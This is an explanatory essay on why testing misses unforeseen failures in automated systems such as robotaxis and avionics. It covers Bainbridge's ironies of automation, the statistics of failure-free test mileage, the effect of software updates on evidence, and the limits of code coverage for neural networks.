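# Unforeseen failures of autonomous systems in transport and medicine, and why testing misses them

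## How automation moves error from the operator to the machine and its makers

Automation gives a machine a task that a person used to do. Autopilots hold aircraft on course, pumps meter drugs into patients, and driverless cars carry paying passengers in some American cities. Part of the appeal is safety, since automation removes some of the errors people make when they get tired, look away or forget steps. But people also design the machine, collect the data that shape its behaviour, maintain it, supervise it and help it remotely when its program cannot resolve a situation. Each of these jobs can introduce errors that were not possible when a person did the task, so accident counts are needed to tell whether the total rises or falls.

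Automation changes when people make mistakes as well as who makes them. A driver who runs a red light makes the mistake seconds before a crash, but a programmer can make one years earlier that goes unnoticed until particular circumstances expose it. Engineers call such a hidden fault latent. The hardest failures for any test programme to catch are unforeseen failures, those that no one had listed as possible when engineers designed and tested the system.

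### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which comes from process control, the running of chemical works and power stations. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, recounts that managers, designers and regulators called for taking operators out of such systems after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Bainbridge started from the designer's view that the operator is unreliable and should be removed, and explained why this would not work.

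That view has two flaws. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble in operation. Bainbridge had little data on this because people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them, as the figures were hard to interpret. The second flaw, which takes up most of her paper, is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. She called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, the operator watches the automation and takes over when it fails.

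Taking over from the machine and monitoring it are both harder than they look. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual, but their skills have faded from lack of practice. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in suddenly lacks that knowledge. Monitoring is hard because attention to a display on which little happens fades within about half an hour. Later experiments on supervision take this finding much further. Companies also install the computer because it decides faster, and on more variables, than a person can, so nobody can check its decisions as they happen.

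Bainbridge also described a failure caused by automation itself, in which an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault and so hides it until the trend is beyond control. A person working the valves by hand might have noticed that they needed more and more effort to compensate.

The operators she described were still in the control room, but a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. The takeover half of her argument has partly lapsed, because nobody in the car has to suddenly take over the steering. But the designer's errors remain, and so do the awkward leftover tasks, which now go to staff in another building.

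### The version for self-driving cars

In 2023, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator), restated the argument for cars in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that human errors in coding replace human errors in operation, so the human contribution to a crash moves from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, where it is latent and therefore harder to deal with. She blamed faulty software for four crashes between October 2021 and March 2023 involving Pony.ai, TuSimple and Cruise vehicles.

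Four crashes show that such errors happen, but not how often, or whether the cars crash less often than human drivers. Cummings is a sharp critic of the industry, but she also called it irresponsible to demand a ban.

Cummings's term "coding" is too narrow even for her own examples. Much of a self-driving car's program consists of learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it line by line. People label thousands of images as car, pedestrian or tree, and the fitting process adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. If the collection lacks some kind of object, whoever assembled it made the mistake, even though no line of code is wrong. Errors can also arise in maintenance. Streets change, new scooters and buses appear, and a component that fitted last year's traffic can fit this year's badly. Engineers call this model drift. Cummings classified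 Cruise's March 2023 collision with an articulated bus as model drift, because the program had estimated the position of the bus's rear end from the dimensions of an ordinary bus.

Errors can also come from remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer a vehicle's questions without driving it. In January 2026, a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. It then drove past the bus after a remote agent in Michigan wrongly answered that it was not a school bus with active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident-investigation board. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so ordinary drivers made the same mistake.

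A careless driver endangers the people around one car, but a mistake in shared software is present in every car that runs it. It can produce a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes many units fail together. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's recall of November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Shared software also lets a company correct a mistake across its whole fleet, which it could not do with human drivers. The remedy in this recall was a software update, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

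### Where the 94 percent comes from

People who argue for removing the driver often cite the claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. The figure usually comes from NHTSA's statistical summary *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015). Between July 2005 and December 2007, the agency's investigators went to crash scenes across the country and collected a sample of 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.19 million. For each crash they normally recorded a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, which was often the last failure in the causal chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to the vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment in 2 percent. In the rest, the reason was unknown.

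NHTSA wrote in the same document that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticised organisations for citing it as the cause anyway. A 1979 US study produced a similar figure, finding that driver error contributed to 92.6 percent of accidents, according to Visual Expert. But these figures do not imply that automated cars would prevent 94 percent of crashes.

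If a driver enters a badly lit curve a little too fast on worn tyres and crashes, the investigator can record only one cause and writes down the driver, although better lighting or new tyres might also have prevented the crash. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes the psychologist James Reason, who said that operators, the last people in such a chain, usually add "the final garnish to a lethal brew". The 2 percent attributed to vehicles is also doubtful, because investigators looked at vehicles only from the outside. They found bad tyres and brakes but could easily miss internal faults.

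The breakdown of driver errors weakens the inference further. Among crashes assigned to drivers, 41 percent involved failures of recognition, such as distraction or not looking properly, 33 percent involved poor decisions, such as speeding or misjudging a gap, 11 percent involved poor execution, and 7 percent involved sleep and similar lapses. A machine does not doze or read messages, but recognition failures and lapses together account for only about 45 percent of all the crashes. Even that figure overstates the errors that automation necessarily removes, since a camera system can also miss a pedestrian. An automated vehicle must still judge speed, gaps and other people's intentions, and it does so better than a driver only if its makers built it to.

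The most serious objection is that the survey covered only crashes that human drivers had. It did not record the crashes they avoided by reading a police officer's gesture or guessing that a child would follow a ball, and it could not include kinds of crashes that only machines cause. Predicting the net effect of automation would require subtracting the crashes it adds from those it prevents, and the 94 percent figure includes no estimate of the added crashes.

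### Faults, requirements and operating conditions

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can fail to do what safety requires, such as not detecting a pedestrian or braking hard for a shadow. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or seriously injure people. Engineers try to list the failure modes of such a system and deal with each.

How engineers deal with a failure depends on its cause. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks. Engineers can measure how often this happens by running many copies of the part, and they can protect against it with spares. A design fault is a mistake in the requirements, the design or its implementation. It is present in every copy from the start and takes effect whenever its triggering conditions occur. Suppose that a control computer breaks down at random once in 100,000 hours on average. The probability that two independent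 computers both break down in a given hour is about one in ten billion. But if both run the same faulty program, the second adds no protection against that fault, because the same input makes both fail.

There is a similar gap between verification and validation. Verification shows that a system meets its written requirements, while validation shows that it is safe enough for its real use. A car might satisfy every requirement on traffic lights and still be unsafe at a junction where an officer is waving traffic through, because the requirements don't cover officers directing traffic.

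Makers state the limits of a system's use as operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, patients or uses for which they designed it. Engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain", a term from J3016, the vocabulary for automated driving that the engineering body SAE International maintains. The limits can concern geography, traffic, speed or type of road, according to ANSI (2018), the American standards institute. Within these limits, an automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software together, does the whole driving task without a human driver. SAE distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant person drives the vehicle, according to the trade magazine Assembly.

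### How aviation grades failures

Aviation has the most developed scheme for deciding how much effort to put into preventing a failure. The worse a failure's effect, the rarer the failure must be. The US Federal Aviation Administration describes this scheme in its guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity class | Typical effect | Upper limit, average probability per flight hour |
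|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to be relied on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

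A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The one-in-a-billion limit goes back to the Concorde programme, when British regulators wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic failures to stay below one in ten million per flight hour. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each one a hundredth of the total. The limit therefore depends on a round-number guess at how many failure modes exist, and a failure mode that nobody has identified gets no share of the allowed risk and no analysis.

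The FAA also applies these numbers only to "statistically controllable" hazards, which in practice means things like component breakdowns. It does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, and it counts a set of failures as single if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. For mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, it relies on "development assurance", a planned process of reviews and checks that grows stricter with the severity of the possible effect. It does so because exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, since engineers cannot determine every state the system can enter, or impractical, since there would be too many tests. Anyone who sets one in a billion as the target for a learned driving program is applying the number to a kind of fault for which the FAA does not use it.

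In aviation safety assessments, two deaths are enough for a failure to count as "catastrophic", although in general use the word means harm on a very large scale.

### Three reasons why a failure goes untested

Testing misses some failures because nobody imagined them. Engineers write tests from a list of hazards, so tests catch an unlisted hazard only by luck. Bainbridge made the same point about training operators: "Unknown faults cannot be simulated". Cummings gives the example of phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no evident reason. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. Complaints are not confirmed events, but these suggest that owners were finding the problem.

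Engineers anticipate other failures, but these are too rare to appear in most tests. If a fault occurs on average once in a hundred million miles, a test of one million miles has about a 1% chance of revealing it. Engineers can stage the event on a track or in a simulator, but this tests only their own version of it and does not show how often the real one occurs.

The remaining failures are ones that somebody knew about and judged unimportant, sometimes because they misjudged the harm and sometimes because they assumed someone else would cope. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. Its guidance lets analysts assume that pilots will respond successfully if they can recognise the warning and the response does not overload them. The agency asks specialists to check those two conditions first, in a simulator if necessary. Bainbridge attacked this same assumption,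 though it may be fair for well-drilled airline crews.

It is not always clear whether designers overlooked a failure or foresaw it and discounted it. Makers of robotaxis programmed them to stop when the software cannot resolve its uncertainty, which Cummings calls an important safety feature. Stopped cars then blocked junctions, sometimes for hours, and kept emergency vehicles out. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a 2026 CNN investigation that still found trouble with emergency response. The designers certainly knew that the cars would stop, but an outsider cannot tell without the company's records whether they also foresaw that a stopped car could block a fire engine.

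These three kinds of failure need different remedies. Engineers need a wider search to find failures that nobody imagined, and it should include people who do not share the designers' assumptions. Rare failures require far more exposure, or some way to provoke the event deliberately. If engineers dismissed a failure, someone with authority needs to reopen that judgement, because another million test miles may only produce more records of a problem the company has already decided to ignore.

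## How much failure-free operation it takes to show that a system is safe

A test of one million miles will probably miss a fault that occurs once in a hundred million miles. A short calculation gives the required test length, which is usually longer than anyone can run for the failure rates people want from aircraft and cars.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate r, and its failures are independent. Over n hours or miles it fails rn times on average, and the probability that it never fails is exp(−rn). A system that fails once in a thousand hours on average still has a 37% chance of completing a thousand-hour test without a failure, so passing such a test is only weak evidence that a system fails less often than that.

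To rule out a failure rate of r or worse with 95% confidence, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a system with failure rate r would complete it without failure only 5% of the time. The probability that such a system has no failures over an exposure of n is exp(−rn), which equals 0.05 when rn is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The required exposure is therefore about 3/r.

Aviation allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so a test would need about 3 billion hours without one. Running day and night, one unit would take about 342,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand units would take 342 years. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that its driverless cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death.

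The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would fail the test at least 95% of the time. People often misread it as the probability that the system is safe. To calculate that probability, an assessor also has to estimate how likely the system was to be safe before the test began.

Many good systems would also fail the test. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74%. If one death occurs, the company can keep driving, but the total it needs rises to about 435 million miles.

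Testing works well when the required failure rate is not very low. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. By the same formula, about 3,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support that claim at 95% confidence. Flight-control software is harder to verify by testing because it runs continuously and its tolerable failure rate is far lower.

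### Butler and Finelli's argument about software

Software does not wear out, and a program either handles a given input correctly or it doesn't. It can still have a failure rate, because its inputs come from the outside world in an unpredictable order, so the failures arrive as if at random. Butler and Finelli, who both worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, used this model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that no feasible amount of testing could show that life-critical software is reliable enough.

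Butler and Finelli gave the example of a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait, on average, about 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten.

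Reliability-growth models predict a program's reliability from its history of repairs. Engineers run the program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again, and the model extrapolates the improving trend to the latest version. In one earlier experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures, which implied that each repair cut the failure probability to roughly a quarter of its previous value. If the trend held, engineers would reach the target after 23 repairs. But each successive fault takes longer to find because it causes failures less often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

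Even with faster testing, finding the last fault can take decades unless the system is very slow. Butler and Finelli also considered a system that receives one input a minute and is tested at a thousand times its normal speed. Finding its last fault would still take 19 to 66 years. If a system received only one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, it would take about 1.3 years. Aircraft controls receive ten or more inputs a second, and testers also have to determine whether each output was correct.

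Growth models have a second weakness, which matters more for driverless cars. If the latest software change has broken the trend and made the car much worse, the model will go on predicting improvement until the next failure. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied several growth models to 51 months of data from Waymo's test cars, which included 528 disengagements (occasions when control passed to the test driver). After some correction, most of the models agreed on a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. The researchers recommended such forecasts for planning tests but, because of this weakness, warned against using them to judge safety.

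The other way to address the problem is to have separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, then run them together and use the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Engineers could estimate each version's failure rate and multiply, without waiting for the whole system to fail.

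The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent versions would. This is not very surprising, since an input that confuses one programmer can easily confuse another. Without independence, the failure rate in the three-version example could be as high as about one per hundred hours.

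To test whether their own versions fail independently, engineers would have to look for joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures they wanted to avoid waiting for. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together once in several billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in 10 million. A century of testing would still have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might then conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

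Voting and repair may still make a program much safer, and Butler and Finelli expected engineers to go on using multiple versions. They objected to the failure rate claimed for the result. They saw only two options, relaxing the requirement to a rate that tests can measure or giving up on measuring it by experiment. The FAA in effect takes the second option for design faults by relying on "development assurance".

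### What a clean record lets an assessor claim

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), they called a requirement "ultra-high reliability" if failure-free testing alone could not support it in any feasible time. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) concludes from this line of work that substantial confidence in such a system must come partly from sources other than observed safe operation.

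A failure-free record by itself is weak evidence of safety. If an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then watches a system run for n hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another m hours without failing is n/(n + m). After a thousand failure-free hours, the probability of another thousand is therefore one half, and the probability of another billion is about one in a million.

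According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### The mileages for driverless cars

The best-known version of the calculation for cars comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. They called this a lower bound, since it assumes nobody dies in that distance.

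Even that much driving shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are better is harder because the two fatality rates may be close. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars killed 20% fewer people per mile, it would take about 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference at 95% confidence, or 225 years for the same fleet.

The number is so large because small differences in death rates are hard to distinguish from chance. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 43. That gap of 11 deaths is only just large enough to rule out luck as a likely explanation. A fleet that really is 20% safer therefore has only a 50% chance of showing it in 5 billion miles. By the same formula, an 80% chance takes about 11 billion miles. If a company wants to show an improvement half as large, it needs more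 than four times the mileage.

A company might instead want to know its cars' death rate to within 20%, without comparing it to anything. If that rate equals the human one, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to record 96 deaths. Safer cars would have to drive even farther to record that many.

The safety engineer Peter Bishop objected to counting deaths, because seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal and will still do so in driverless cars. In a mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) used RAND's graph to estimate that about a million miles would show a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred cars could drive that in a year. His estimate is about right, since the formula gives about 1.6 million miles using reported crashes and about 0.8 million after allowing for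 unreported ones. Kalra and Paddock themselves wrote that a few million miles could be enough to test crash and injury rates.

Counting crashes is a sensible way to make the problem manageable, but we can infer the death rate from it only if a driverless car's crashes are as likely to be fatal as an ordinary car's. Automation may change how often crashes are fatal. A car that avoids almost every parking scrape but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at speed could crash rarely and still have a high death rate.

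### Starting from what the assessor already believes

The RAND calculation ignores everything the company knew before it began driving. A Bayesian calculation starts with a "prior", which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it as the miles accumulate. If the test produces no failures, though, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify the probability they assign to every possible rate. People tend to choose a convenient prior, which can make the result more optimistic than they intended.

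Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less information from the assessor. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states an engineering goal for the death rate, a confidence that the car already meets it, and the lowest death rate any car could achieve, given that tyres and engines sometimes fail. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim and reports that confidence.

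In the main example, the engineering goal is a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, but the claim to be proved is only that the car is no worse than human drivers. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before the test that the car meets the goal. If no deaths occur, the least favourable prior puts that 90% on a car that only just meets the goal and the other 10% on a car only just worse than human drivers, because that is the bad car most likely to complete the test without a death. The odds therefore start at 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and a final confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1.

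Each death-free mile slightly raises the odds that the car is the good one, because the bad one was more likely to kill someone on it. Over n miles the odds grow by a factor of about exp(rn), where r is the human death rate. An assessor who starts 90% confident and wants to reach 95% needs the odds to grow by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. One who starts 10% confident needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who starts at even odds needs about 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure.

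| What the company wants to show, at 95% confidence | Calculation | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, no deaths in the test | Kalra and Paddock | 275 million |
| The same | Zhao and colleagues, 90% confident beforehand | 69 million |
| The same | Zhao and colleagues, 10% confident beforehand | 476 million |
| 20% safer than human drivers, with about 43 deaths | Kalra and Paddock | 5 billion |
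| The same | Zhao and colleagues, 90% confident beforehand | 79 billion |

The company can drive the smaller number of miles in the second row only if it already has other evidence that its car is safe. It must start out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the 69 million miles only raise its confidence in the much weaker claim from at least 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simulation, or from a simple backup system that stops the car safely and contains no learned components, so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. In the 2019 paper, they conceded that finding support for strong enough prior beliefs "remains an unsolved problem".

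The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the assessor did not specify, but it takes the assessor's 90% confidence as given. If that figure is too high, the test will be too short. Unforeseen failures make this problem worse, because engineers do not lower their confidence in the backup system to account for a hazard missing from their list.

Deaths during the test greatly increase the driving this method requires, as the last row shows. A car that met the goal would rarely kill anyone, so each death is strong evidence against the belief that shortened the test. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however far the cars drive, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below that goal.

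Another way to shorten the test is to claim safety for a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that aircraft of the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might amount to only a thousand. A thousand flights cannot show that the type will be safe for its whole life. But a regulator may need confidence only for the first six months and the few aircraft then in service. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet.

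Researchers call this staged approach "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a version for driverless cars, developed by Bishop and others, that uses conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage. It seems a reasonable way to introduce a system whose safety nobody can prove in advance, but the early passengers and everyone else on the road take part in the test.

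### What the calculations assume

All these mileages hold only if the failure rate is constant. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate changed during a mission, even more testing would be needed, because engineers would have to estimate it separately for each point. For example, if a program has a counter that overflows after 200 days of continuous running, testers who restart the program every morning could run it for a million days and never see the failure.

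The calculations also treat each mile as an independent trial, but miles on the same quiet street in the same weather are closer to a single trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence in the car eventually starts to fall as failure-free miles accumulate, because the perfect record makes it seem more likely that the miles were not independent. A few failures followed by a long run without any can dispel that doubt, since they make it more likely that the later successes reflect a low failure rate.

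Test miles must also resemble the miles the car will drive in service. Suppose that heavy rain at night makes up 1% of real driving but only 0.1% of the test. For faults that appear only in those conditions, 275 million test miles provide as much evidence as 27.5 million miles of real driving. If the test fleet never drives in heavy rain at night, the test provides no evidence about those faults. Listing the permitted operating conditions does not solve this, because the failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs.

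Assessors must also be able to recognise a failure. Deaths are easy to recognise, but companies that want quicker answers count smaller events. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can override a car's planned movement. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. If it brakes and no accident follows, analysts cannot tell from the log alone whether braking was necessary, so they must reconstruct what would have happened without it. Many logs record only that a failure occurred, not which of the two kinds it was. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors using such coarse data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

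### Why each software update weakens the evidence

When a company fixes a fault in its cars' software, the new version is no longer the program that drove the test miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that test evidence supports a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software. With ordinary code, engineers can sometimes trace what a change affects and argue that the rest behaves as before. The paper considers reusing old data probably infeasible for learned components, because engineers cannot explain the components' behaviour well enough to make that argument.

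The strict rule would make road testing almost worthless for a company that updates its software often. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars drives about 1.8 million miles a month. If the company updates every month and restarts the count from zero, a month without a death rules out only death rates above about 160 per 100 million miles. That limit is roughly 150 times the human rate, and more months of testing would not lower it.

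Companies can reply that they have good reason to think each new version is no worse than the last. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers have long used the history of an old machine to assess its replacement, at least for mechanical parts. The same reasoning can apply to software if the assessor states how sure the company is that the new version is no worse.

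Zhao and colleagues calculated how far an old version's safety record can support claims about an updated one. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the safety claim in their example. If the company is certain that the update is no less safe, it needs no new miles to make the same claim about it. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

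The new version needs 170 million miles, when the old one needed only 69 million, because the assessor started with weaker beliefs about it. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the strict engineering goal, but assumed only that the new one was probably no worse than the old. Past a certain point, more driving with the old version increases the mileage that the new version needs. An extraordinarily good record makes the old version look very safe, which gives more weight to the possibility that the new version is less safe.

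A change of surroundings creates the same difficulty, even with unchanged software. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticised the usual practice of either keeping all the old evidence or throwing it all away. They considered a car tested in a city in autumn and winter and then used there in spring and summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% sure that the summer conditions are no worse, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. A thousand failure-free winter situations then count for as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones, and extra winter testing adds less and less.

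The argument that updates are no worse is sound in principle, but it needs a certainty that is hard to reach. A company can rerun its old tests on the new version and drive it through millions of simulated miles. These checks will catch many errors, but they are weakest against new failures that nobody has thought of, which are also the most likely to make the new version worse without anyone noticing. Small doubts also add up over many updates. If a company is 99% sure that each monthly update is no worse than the version it replaces, and the doubts are independent, the chance that this is true of all twelve updates in a year is about 89%.

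Freezing the software would keep the old evidence valid, but every known fault would remain unfixed while the vehicles accumulated more miles. Few regulators would want that if a fault were dangerous.

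## Why tests miss failures in programs that nobody fully understands

Airlines cannot wait a billion flight hours to learn whether an aircraft's flight-control software is safe enough, so regulators want evidence from the program itself as well as from its operation. Engineers check the program piece by piece against a written description of what it should do. They can check very little of a learned component this way.

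### How engineers check ordinary aviation software

The rules for airborne software are in DO-178C, a standard written by an international committee and accepted by American and European regulators. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do and break it down into narrower requirements until each is precise enough to program. "Never reverse the engines' thrust in flight" might become "allow reverse thrust only if the wheels carry weight and the throttle is at idle". They then record which lines of code carry out each requirement and which tests check it. They also test the program with broken equipment and invalid inputs, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

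After running the tests, engineers measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. How thorough the tests must be depends on the software's level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic in the aviation sense, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The reverse-thrust rule needs three tests for this, one in which both conditions hold and one for each condition holding alone.

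If the tests check every requirement and some code has still never run, engineers have to explain what that code is for. A requirement may be missing, or a programmer may have added something nobody asked for. Measuring code coverage is therefore one of the few routine checks that can reveal behaviour nobody had listed. Even full coverage does not prove that the program is right, because the requirements may be wrong.

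### Why the method breaks down for learned components

Engineers can make parts of the requirement "recognise a pedestrian" precise, such as the distance and the lighting, but they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. The description would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and a man carrying a mattress. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody has a short, explicit statement of which outputs should follow from which inputs. Labelled images take the place of that statement, but they define the right answer only for the images in the set.

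Tracing each requirement to the part of the program that meets it also fails for a trained neural network, which is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. The program multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. Engineers can check the short code for this arithmetic in the ordinary way, but the network's ability to detect pedestrians depends on the weights, and no particular weight corresponds to a requirement.

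Tests can cover every state of every unit in a network and still miss a failure, as a toy example shows. Suppose a car must brake for anything on the road more than half a metre wide or tall. Its network has two units, one that switches on for wide objects and one that switches on for tall ones. The car should brake when either unit is on, but the network brakes only when both are. An engineer tests it with a parked van, which switches both units on, and the car brakes. She then tries a drinks can, which leaves both off, and the car drives on. Both responses are correct, and each unit has now been tested both on and off. But a pedestrian seen from the side is tall and narrow, so only one unit switches on and the car does not brake.

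Training could easily leave this mistake in place, since a count of two sorts vans from litter perfectly. In hand-written code, the level A rule would have exposed the mistake by requiring a test in which only the height condition held. Engineers could also test all four combinations of the toy network's units. But the number of combinations doubles with every unit added, and 300 units have about 10^90, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Driving networks have far more than 300 units.

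The usual measure, coverage, is even weaker in practice than in the toy example. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. That leaves engineers no unexecuted code to investigate. The FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems therefore cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

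Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics makers, stress that a neural network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs generally get similar answers. But it is hard to know what a network will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Mathematical proof could in principle settle this for some properties, but Jackson and colleagues judged in 2021 that the available tools could not handle the size of deep networks. Better tools would solve only part of the problem. They might prove that changing a few pixels never alters a network's answer, but proving the answer right would also require a precise definition of what the network is supposed to recognize, such as a pedestrian.

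### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Developers usually use a test score in place of a requirement. They set aside some of their labelled data, train the network on the rest and measure how often it is right on the part they set aside. A high score shows that the network did more than memorise its training examples, but gives much less information about how it reached its answers.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, named this problem "underspecification". The same data and training method can produce many different models that score equally well, and which one the developers get can depend on the random numbers that set the weights before training. In one example, they trained several versions of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only those random numbers. The versions scored almost the same on the standard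 test, but their scores varied much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A hospital with that camera could have received a good version or a poor one, and its staff could not have told which from the standard test.

They also illustrated the point with the standard epidemic model, in which each infected person passes on the disease at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D. Suppose the early figures show growth of 10% a day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 5 days fits them, and so does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20 days. In the first case about 6% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 30%. More early data of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases, because their curves only separate later.

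A bigger test set from the same source also does little to help with a network. Developers need a test on which the candidate networks give different results, such as photographs from another camera, but someone first has to suspect that the camera matters. D'Amour and colleagues recommended designing such stress tests around the intended use. This is good advice, but someone still has to think of the hazards to test for.

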